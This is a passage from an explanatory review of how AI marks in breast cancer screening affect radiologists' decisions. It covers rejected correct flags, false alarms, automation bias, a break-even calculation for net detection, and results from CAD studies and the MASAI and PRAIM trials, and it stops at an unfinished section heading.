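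Even a correctly placed AI mark may point to something that radiologists can't recognise as cancer. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026) looked back at mammograms taken before a cancer diagnosis. One AI model had marked the right place in 26 examinations from four years before diagnosis, and radiologists reviewing them saw nothing or only a non-specific sign in 23. The same was true of 31 of the 35 examinations it had marked correctly from two years before diagnosis. Rejecting these marks was defensible, and further tests at that stage might not have found the cancer either.

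In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) identified 11 cancers that an AI system had flagged and at least one radiologist had not. Their median size was 21 mm, compared with 9 mm for 15 cancers that the AI had missed and at least one radiologist had caught. When 14 radiologists reassessed the 11 cancers, they called them very likely malignant in only about a third of the readings. A radiologist could therefore look at such a cancer after a correct AI prompt and still see nothing alarming.

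Consensus conferences also dismiss flags raised by radiologists. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists in a Swiss screening programme had noted an abnormality at the previous screen in 26.1% of the women later diagnosed with an interval cancer. The consensus conference sent 13.5% for further tests, which found no cancer, and dismissed the rest. Conferences therefore reject AI flags partly because their job is to cut recalls.

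ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, offers a direct comparison. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently, and a consensus discussion considered every examination that any of them flagged. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and multiplying them gives the third:

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
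|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

A flag from both radiologists led to a recall about 12 times as often as a flag from the AI alone, but to only slightly more detected cancers per flag. This suggests that the discussions gave the AI's opinion too little weight, but the radiologists may have picked out nearly all the cancers among the AI's flags. The trial's analysis of interval cancers should show how many cancers they dismissed.

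Two other prospective studies have the same gap. In GEMINI, an evaluation in Aberdeen, staff saw the AI's opinion only when it favoured recalling a woman who had not been recalled after routine reading (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). They reviewed 1,345 such examinations among 10,889 women, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Arbitrators had already considered four of those 11 cases without recalling the women, so the AI's flag changed some minds. Three years of follow-up will show whether any of the 1,290 women they did not recall had cancer.

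In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent an extra 861 examinations to the consensus conference. The conference recalled 149 more women and found 10 more cancers. The researchers counted a woman as free of cancer if the conference did not recall her, so the study can't show whether the software was right about any of the other 712.

### Whether false alarms teach readers to ignore true ones

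Alarm designers set thresholds low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms are false. People who work with these alarms may then respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon (*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*).

Screening conditions could lead radiologists to reject correct AI flags. In Aberdeen, about one in 120 of the AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would have been right about 99% of the time, based on the cancers diagnosed so far. Radiologists also get faster feedback on false marks than on correct marks they dismiss. Further tests soon show when a woman was recalled because of a false mark, but a cancer that was correctly marked and dismissed may not come to light for years, and the radiologist may never hear of it.

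Readers can reasonably give little weight to a mark that is usually wrong, provided that they still examine the marked area. In Aberdeen, 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 17% when the review took one to two minutes. A short review can be adequate, since some benign findings take only a moment to recognise, and 3 of the 11 extra cancers came from the short reviews.

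Readers rejected far more of the marks made by older software. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the computer's marks. Most of those must have been false, but readers also reject correct marks. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) had eight radiologists read 300 mammograms, including 66 with cancers that radiologists had missed in practice. The readers ignored 71% of the correct marks. These were difficult cancers, and the readers had committed to an answer before they saw the marks, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary cancers.

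Nishikawa and colleagues thought radiologists had little chance to learn the software's value because it rarely marks a cancer they have missed, according to Health Imaging's report on their *AJR* paper. A radiologist who recognises only a third of those marks may have to read several thousand mammograms before the software proves useful. Less experienced readers ignored fewer correct marks and gained more from them.

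These mammography studies don't show that false alarms caused the rejections, because none of them varied the number of false marks between groups of readers and compared how often they accepted the same correct marks. The closest evidence is from Warren and colleagues, who found that women with cancer whose recall the arbitrators overruled had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. The extra marks may have distracted the arbitrators or made the correct one less credible. They may also have been more common in breasts that were hard to read, where arbitrators would have rejected more marks anyway.

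Experiments in other fields have had mixed results on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own experiment, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. In one of the cited studies, drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. Radiologists who have stopped paying attention to AI marks might likewise be less misled when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

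Current software gives fewer false alarms. Warren and colleagues counted 0.12 false marks per woman, compared with 1.59 in an earlier NHS study of older software. But this may not restore readers' trust if it depends on the share of marks that are correct. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey about a program that looks for bleeding inside the skull, only 12 of 65 radiologists agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. A third thought the time spent on false alerts outweighed the program's benefits.

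### What readers can check at the marked spot

Some false alarms are much easier to dismiss than others. In Strasbourg, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on macrocalcifications, which are coarse, usually harmless calcium deposits. They corrected 46% on benign microcalcifications but only 21% on benign masses. A reader can often recognise a harmless calcification by its shape, but a benign mass can look much like a cancer.

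Many false alarms from current software are relatively easy to reject. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had scored in the top 5% for risk, although no cancer appeared over the next six years. About 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications alone. None were on a spiculated (spiky-edged) mass, the most common sign among 120 cancers with similarly high scores. Two radiologists had originally read each of the 120 healthy mammograms as negative, so the sample leaves out false alarms that might have fooled them.

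Readers can also check a warning against earlier mammograms. Martiniussen and colleagues had two radiologists, who knew there was no cancer, review the healthy mammograms. They gave the lowest suspicion score to 93% of those that came with earlier images and 58% of those that did not. In Aberdeen, readers gave "no notable change" since the last mammogram as the reason for 54% of their decisions not to recall.

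That reasoning can fail for slow-growing cancers, which may look much the same as they did two years earlier. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI detected in the German study were of a type that usually grows slowly. Of the 93 women with cancer whom Warren and colleagues' arbitrators did not recall, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI had not analysed those images, which gave the arbitrators a further reason to trust their own comparison.

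Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* reports that Nishikawa's readers were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt if the cancer was visible in both views of the breast but the computer had marked it in only one. They may have taken the missing mark as a sign that the finding was only overlapping tissue.

A false alarm is more persuasive if the image already looks doubtful. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, false labels on healthy but doubtful chest X-rays raised the share that radiologists called abnormal from 51% to between 80% and 86%. Drawing a box around the suspicious area did not clearly reduce that share. By contrast, false alarms did almost no harm in the industrial inspection experiment in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), where participants only had to see whether there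 was a fault at the marked spot. The same difference may help explain why Taib and colleagues' readers recalled fewer healthy women after seeing false marks, while Bernstein's readers called more healthy chests abnormal.

In the Amsterdam mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists followed 58% of the AI suggestions that were too high and 73% of those that were too low, so they rejected false alarms more often than false reassurance. But they were barely better than chance at choosing when to disagree. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. Disagreeing at random would have made them wrong at least 73% of the time, because the AI was right in 73% of cases.

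### Knowing who made the mark

When readers are given another opinion on a mammogram, being told whose opinion it is seems to affect them less than what they can see in the image. The best evidence that it has any effect comes from Strasbourg, where revealing the first reader's identity raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1% (p = 0.029). These rates match 60 and 84 corrections, each out of 440 readings. Because the 440 include readings with nothing to correct, the rates don't measure the share of errors that readers caught.

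Sossavi and colleagues conclude that transparency about AI makes readers more critical. In their abstract, they describe a comparison of AI first readings, but in their results they refer to knowing the first reader's identity, whether AI or human. In their regression model, which pooled AI and human first readings, disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42%. Readers may have become more sceptical of the AI, or more careful whenever they knew whose work they were checking. They had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures beforehand, so they knew what to look for when told a box was the AI's.

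Gaube and colleagues labeled some advice as coming from AI, although people had written all of it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy in their experiment whichever label it had.

Radiologists' statements about their trust in AI are a poor guide to how they will act. In the survey about bleeding inside the skull, half of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the program when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it did not. Yet Bernstein's planted labels repeatedly changed correct readings, which would hardly ever happen if radiologists in general behaved as those in the survey said they did.

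## Calculating the net effect in a screening population

A radiologist who uses AI will find some cancers they would otherwise have missed, and miss some they would otherwise have found. Whether women benefit overall depends on how strongly the AI influences the radiologist and how often it is right. Reader experiments measure this influence, but most include far more AI errors than screening does, so their results don't apply directly to a screening population.

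### Weighing gains against losses

Let *a* be the share of cancers that the AI flags. On those cancers, the AI's output raises the readers' sensitivity by *g*. On the cancers it misses, a share of 1 − *a*, its output lowers their sensitivity by *d*. Weighting each change by the share of cancers it affects gives:

net change in sensitivity = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *d*

Gains and losses cancel out when the two terms are equal, so the break-even gain is:

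*g* = *d* × (1 − *a*) / *a*

Suppose that 10,000 women attend, 60 have cancer, and the AI flags 51 of the cancers (85%) and misses 9. If *d* is 0.32, the fall in median sensitivity that Taib and colleagues measured on cancers their AI product had missed, readers miss 9 × 0.32 ≈ 2.9 cancers that they would have found unaided. To make up for this, they must find 2.9 more of the 51 flagged cancers, a gain in sensitivity of 5.6 percentage points. If they gain 10 points instead, they find 5.1 more, and the programme detects about 2.2 more cancers overall than it would with unaided reading.

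The break-even gain depends heavily on how many cancers the AI flags:

| Cancers the AI flags (*a*) | Cancers it misses, of 60 | Cancers readers lose (*d* = 0.32) | Break-even gain on flagged cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18 | 5.8 | 13.7 points |
| 85% | 9 | 2.9 | 5.6 points |
| 95% | 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 points |

Some of these gains may not be achievable. Readers who already find 90% of the flagged cancers unaided can gain at most 10 percentage points on them, so an AI that flags 70% of cancers would do net harm if *d* is 0.32. The gains also depend on readers accepting correct flags, and the second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues dismissed some of these.

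Lowering the AI's threshold raises *a* but also flags more women without cancer. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports an evaluation by Milch and colleagues of an AI that sorts mammograms by risk. When only "elevated risk" counted as positive, the AI flagged 14.0% of examinations and 74.4% of cancers. When "intermediate risk" also counted, it flagged 41.8% and 94.0%. With *d* at 0.32, the change would cut the break-even gain from 11.0 points to 2.0. But if 60 in 10,000 women have cancer, the share of flagged women who have it would fall from about 1 in 31 to 1 in 74. Readers would then have good reason to take flags less seriously, which would reduce *g*. They might also trust an unflagged image more, which would increase *d*.

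### The same calculation for false recalls

Let *b* be the share of healthy women whom the AI wrongly flags, *h* the rise in false recalls among those women, and *k* the fall in false recalls among the healthy women it does not flag. Then:

net change in the false-recall rate = *b* × *h* − (1 − *b*) × *k*

The break-even value of *k* is *h* × *b* / (1 − *b*). *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* (Yee) reports a specificity of 94.3% for the AI in AI-STREAM, a Korean screening trial, so *b* is 5.7%. The AI would flag about 567 of the 9,940 healthy women in the example. For comparison, the group screened without AI in the German study by Eisemann and colleagues had 38.3 recalls and 5.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, or about 326 false recalls per 10,000.

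Some experiments find a positive *h* and others do not. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* found that false marks raised the share of readings with some suspicion by 40 percentage points among inexperienced readers and not at all among very experienced ones. If *h* were 20 points in screening, the AI would cause 113 extra false recalls. To offset these, readers would have to avoid 113 false recalls among the women the AI had not flagged, about a third of all the false recalls they would normally make. At 40 points, they would have to avoid 227. A consensus conference would overturn some of the extra recalls before the women were called back.

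Taib and colleagues' readers recalled fewer healthy women after seeing false marks, so *h* is minus 18 points. That figure can't apply to ordinary screening. Without AI, the readers would have recalled 79% of those women. That rate would produce 448 false recalls among the 567 flagged women in the example, more than the German programme had among all its healthy women.

The value of *b* also differs between places. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system installed at two London services. The system would at first have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Doubling *b* doubles the extra false recalls for a given *h*.

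A programme has to weigh the extra cancers found against the extra false recalls. If *g* is 10 points, *h* is 20 points and there is no offsetting fall, the AI in the example would lead radiologists to find 2.2 extra cancers and make 113 extra false recalls, or about 50 false recalls per extra cancer. Without AI, the German programme had about six false recalls for each cancer it found.

### Readers can lose only what they would have found

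*a* and *d* are not independent, although the formula makes them look so. If the AI and the reader tend to miss the same cancers, the AI's errors cause fewer additional misses, because the reader would have missed some of those cancers anyway. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents a model of mammogram reading in which this correlation between human and machine failures is central.

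*d* is the share of AI-missed cancers that readers would find unaided, multiplied by the share of those that they miss when they see the AI's output. In the study by Taib and colleagues, sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so readers missed 45% of the cancers they would have found unaided, and *d* was 0.71 × 0.45 = 0.32. The 71% was measured on 14 cancers chosen for the test. In a population whose AI-missed cancers are harder to find, the same 45% would produce a smaller *d*.

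Studies differ widely on how many AI-missed cancers radiologists find:

- According to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, a commercial AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers, and radiologists had missed about a third of those too. If readers gave up 45% of the remaining two thirds, *d* would be 30 points and the break-even gain 4.9.
- In AI-STREAM, the AI missed 15 of 148 cancers and radiologists found 12 of the 15. Follow-up lasted only a year, which probably exaggerates that share, because a cancer that both miss counts only if someone diagnoses it in time.
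- *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in the other breast of women who had already had the disease. The AI missed 183, and radiologists reading the mammograms had found only 38 of them.

In the study of survivors, the AI and the radiologists missed the same 145 cancers, whereas about 85 would be expected if their misses were unrelated. If readers gave up 45% of 38 cancers, they would lose about 17. To break even, they would need a gain of 6.3 points on the cancers the AI flagged. With *d* = 0.32, they would need a gain of 21.6 points. Doctors had found many of these cancers by ultrasound or other means, so some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

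The length of follow-up matters for the same reason. In the retrospective part of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation*, which covered 115,973 women, the AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had detected, but its sensitivity dropped to 54.1% when the researchers added cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months. Combining the 54.1% with *d* = 0.32 gives a break-even gain of 27 points, but this calculation counts as losses cancers that readers had mostly missed anyway.

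Counting cancers avoids the mistake. The AI missed about 76 of the 876 cancers that screening had detected, and flagged about 282 of the 1,125 that were diagnosed later. If the AI's errors led readers to miss 45% of the 76, they would lose 34 detections, and they would break even by recalling 34 of the 282, or 12%. However, a flag helps only if it is in the right place. At the two services where the researchers could check, the AI had marked the exact spot in 58.1% of the flagged interval cancers and 53.1% of the flagged next-round cancers. If the other services were similar, about 154 of the 282 were marked in the right place, and readers would have to recall 22% of those to break even.

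The formula also treats all cancers as equally important. The same study simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, without letting the AI influence the first reader. The new pairing found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. About nine in ten cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade, so the extra cancers found were not typically less dangerous than those missed. A different AI might find less dangerous cancers and miss more dangerous ones, and researchers can check this only by recording the type of each cancer gained or lost.

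### When two people read each mammogram

With double reading, the loss depends on how many of the readers see the AI's output. Suppose that each reader finds 71% of the AI-missed cancers without AI and 39% with it, and that their misses are independent:

| Who sees the AI's output | At least one reader flags the cancer | Loss | Cancers lost, of the 9 the AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reader | 91.6% | – | – |
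| One reader | 82.3% | 9.3 points | 0.8 |
| Both readers | 62.8% | 28.8 points | 2.6 |

A single reader would lose 2.9 cancers, so adding a second reader who sees the same output gives little protection against the AI's influence, while adding one who doesn't see it prevents most of the loss. Real readers tend to find the same cancers difficult, so the true detection rates would be lower than in the table. The gain on flagged cancers would also be smaller than for a single reader, because two people already find more of them without the AI.

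### Why a test with 30% wrong answers does not give a rate of harm

In the Cologne experiment, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy of about 62% depended largely on the experimenters' decision to make 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. If the suggestions had been wrong in 2% of cases and the readers had responded the same way, their overall accuracy would have been 0.98 × 79.7% + 0.02 × 19.8%, or 78.5%.

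Test sets for missed cancers have the same problem. The AI flagged only 26 of the 40 cancers that Taib and colleagues used, so readers in that test needed a gain of 17.2 points to break even, three times the gain needed in the example where *a* is 0.85. AI could therefore lower the number of cancers these readers find in the test but raise it in a clinic, even if they respond to it the same way in both.

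At best, only readers' response to incorrect AI classifications carries over to a screening population. The rate of harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong about something the reader would have got right. If readers' detection rate for the cancers the AI misses falls by 32 percentage points, they miss an additional 2.9 cancers per 10,000 women screened, or about 5% of all the cancers present.

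### A count from lung pathology

An experiment with a more accurate AI shows how much the choice of denominator matters. For *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases from digital slides, once with AI and once without. The two rounds were four weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which came first. The AI displayed its diagnosis as a label. In 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI (2.3%), the label was wrong:

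| Diagnosis without AI | Diagnosis beside the wrong label | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 |
| Right | Same as the wrong label | 12 |
| Wrong | Same as the wrong label | 81 |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |

The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong label in 93 of the 120 readings. Guo and colleagues report this as adopting the AI's error 77.5% of the time, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 readings changed from right to wrong. They make up 0.2% of all readings with AI, which measures the harm in this set of cases. They also make up 10% of the readings with a wrong label, and 35% of the 34 wrong-label readings in which the pathologist had been right without AI. The 35% indicates how easily a wrong label swayed someone who would otherwise have been right, but it is very uncertain because the 120 readings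 come from just 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists. Some of the 12 changes may also be due to chance.

The published counts are enough to fill in the formula, with correct diagnoses in place of detected cancers. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings, and the pathologists' accuracy in those readings rose by 8.8 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 6.7 points, from 34 correct readings to 26. The net gain is 8.5 points, the same as the overall improvement Guo and colleagues report. Overall, 477 readings changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. The AI's label was correct in 20 of those 32, so automation bias can't explain those 20.

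Harm was rare partly because the AI and the pathologists tended to err on the same cases. When reading without AI, the pathologists were right in 28% of the readings where the AI's label was wrong and 85% of those where it was right.

The 0.2% figure does not predict the effect in mammography, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed cancers when almost everyone is healthy. Software that never flagged anyone would be right for 99.4% of the women in the example but would miss all 60 cancers.

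### Readers who seldom meet a cancer or an AI error

In the example, the AI misses one cancer in about 1,100 examinations. An English reader who reads the minimum of 4,000 examinations a year would see three or four of these cancers in that time, whereas Taib and colleagues' readers saw 14 in 60 examinations. A radiologist in routine screening therefore has far more reason to trust an unflagged image, and that trust may lead them to miss more than 45% of the cancers that the AI misses.

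Readers also miss more cancers when cancer is rare, as Wolfe noted in his editorial on the Dutch experiment. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in routine work than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 mammograms together. The effect also appears in laboratory search tasks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites one in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared 50% of the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

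These two kinds of rarity push *d* in opposite directions. If radiologists in routine work found 50% of the AI-missed cancers unaided instead of 71%, but gave up 60% of those instead of 45%, *d* would be 30 points, almost the same as in the experiment. They would also miss more of the flagged cancers unaided, leaving more for the AI to help them find. The 50% and 60% are invented, and no reader experiment has measured either under screening conditions. Trials in real screening programmes measure the net change directly, but they can't separate the effects of *g* and *d*.

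## What trials and screening programmes show

American radiologists adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography long before anyone had measured how it affected accuracy in ordinary practice. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first program in 1998, and in 2001 radiologists still used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report that by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, and they put its national cost at more than $400 million a year.

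### Computer-aided detection in American practice

Two large studies compared screening with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD in that period, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after. Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when the software was more familiar. In their data, 271 radiologists read 495,818 examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it.

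| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

The only statistically significant difference in the table is the fall in specificity at Fenton's seven facilities. Those facilities recalled 32% more women and did 20% more biopsies after introducing CAD. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives the researchers' estimate that 156 women were recalled unnecessarily for each additional woman diagnosed with cancer.

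Supporters of CAD objected that the study was unfair to it, and Ridley (2007) quotes several of them in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. One said the radiologists using CAD were less experienced and still learning to use it. Another pointed out that the facilities found 34% more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Fenton replied that some DCIS would never have harmed the woman, that the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that leaving out the first three months made no real difference. Lehman and colleagues later left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and their results did not change either.

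Other studies were more favourable to CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found higher sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls when a single reader used CAD. In Britain, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial with 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. The single reader found almost as many cancers. The trial doesn't show whether that reader would have done worse without CAD, so it doesn't conflict with the American results.

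### Weak software or changed readers

The simplest explanation for the American results is poor software. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic case, in which CAD helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find that cancer. Radiologists who dismiss nearly every mark will gain little from the few correct ones.

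Lehman and colleagues, however, found signs that radiologists' sensitivity fell with CAD, which should not happen if readers ignore weak software. Among 107 radiologists who had read some examinations with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. The odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman and colleagues suspect that the radiologists overlooked cancers the program had not marked, an effect Alberdi and colleagues had found in their 2004 experiment. According to Ridley, Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, had already warned radiologists in 2007 not to drop a suspicious finding just because CAD had not marked it.

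The evidence for this loss is thin. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD. At the cancer rate in the whole study, these would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed perhaps two dozen. Many of the radiologists worked with CAD at one site and without it at another, so the equipment and the women screened may have differed too. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result. Neither American study linked the radiologists' decisions to the marks they had seen, so neither can separate the software's poor performance from its influence on readers.

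Fenton later suggested a third explanation, that digital mammography may have improved reading so much that any effect of CAD was too small to detect. He wrote this in a commentary on the 2015 study, which Pillar reports for HealthManagement.org.

### MASAI: one reader who knows the risk score

Modern AI has done better in screening programmes than the older software did. The strongest evidence is from MASAI, a Swedish trial. It was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by January 2026, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

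In the AI group, 7% of examinations went to two radiologists because they had a high-risk score. The readers saw the score from the start, in the worklist and beside the images. The software provided marks only for scores of 8 to 10, and readers saw these at the end.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) write in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that they showed radiologists the AI score early in the hope of creating "a beneficial bias". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is rare among low scores, and miss fewer cancers if they know that it is common among high scores. The same knowledge could also lead them to dismiss a cancer with a low score.

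The main results, including interval cancers over two years, were:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 |
| – in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

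The AI group had 29% more cancers detected, almost the same number of false recalls and 44% fewer readings. The readers often overruled the software. It flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. The researchers had told the readers to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the readers recalled only 38.9%.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers. Before it began, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues decided that AI-supported reading should produce at most 20% more of these cancers than double reading (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to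 1.18), so the trial met its target.

The same confidence interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial hasn't established that AI reduces them. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited the method with a 12% reduction. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

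Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. A programme can raise its sensitivity by finding cancers that would have caused no symptoms before the next screen, or that would never have caused any. Finding the first kind early may help the woman, but finding the second is overdiagnosis and leads to treatment she did not need.

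Chance probably doesn't explain all the extra cancers in the AI group. Including interval cancers, that group had 420 cancers and the control group had 355, although randomisation should have made the true numbers similar. If the AI helped readers find cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screen, which the MASAI researchers plan to study.

Lobular cancer was the only common type that readers found less often with AI (31 cases) than without it (40). These cancers often produce only subtle signs on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software gives them low scores, but an earlier study did not support that, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

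The radiologists' reading may also have changed during the trial. Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the remaining women, so the increase in detection with AI grew from about 20% to nearly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. Chance could explain the change, but if trust did grow, it may also have made the radiologists more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

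### PRAIM: a tag before reading and an alert afterwards

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI, but it wasn't randomised. For each examination, each of the two radiologists could choose between a viewer with AI and their usual one without it. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of them submitted the report in the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

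Radiologists see the software's "normal" tag before they open an examination, but they see its alert only after judging the examination unsuspicious. Eisemann and colleagues say that delaying the alert limits automation bias, but they acknowledge that the tag may exploit this bias by discouraging radiologists from recalling women whose examinations carry it.

Because the tag was visible so early, some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis. They used the pair of readers and the tag to estimate how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, and gave the most weight to examinations that were equally likely to end up in either group.

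After this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was almost unchanged, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it, so much of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have found no effect and found almost none, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer.

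DCIS made up more than half of the extra cancers. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be chance. Data on interval cancers and the next screening round will make it clearer whether the extra DCIS represents earlier treatment or overdiagnosis, but the published results do not include these data.

Radiologists saw an alert that contradicted their reading in 2,233 examinations and changed the reading in 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but each woman had a second reader, who might have found some anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

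Radiologists who rely on the alert might take less care over the first reading, and some of the 204 cancers might then be ones they would have noticed without the software. There is no sign of this in the results. The alerts account for about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, slightly less than the estimated overall gain of 1.0. But that estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

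### Studies that hide the AI from the first readers

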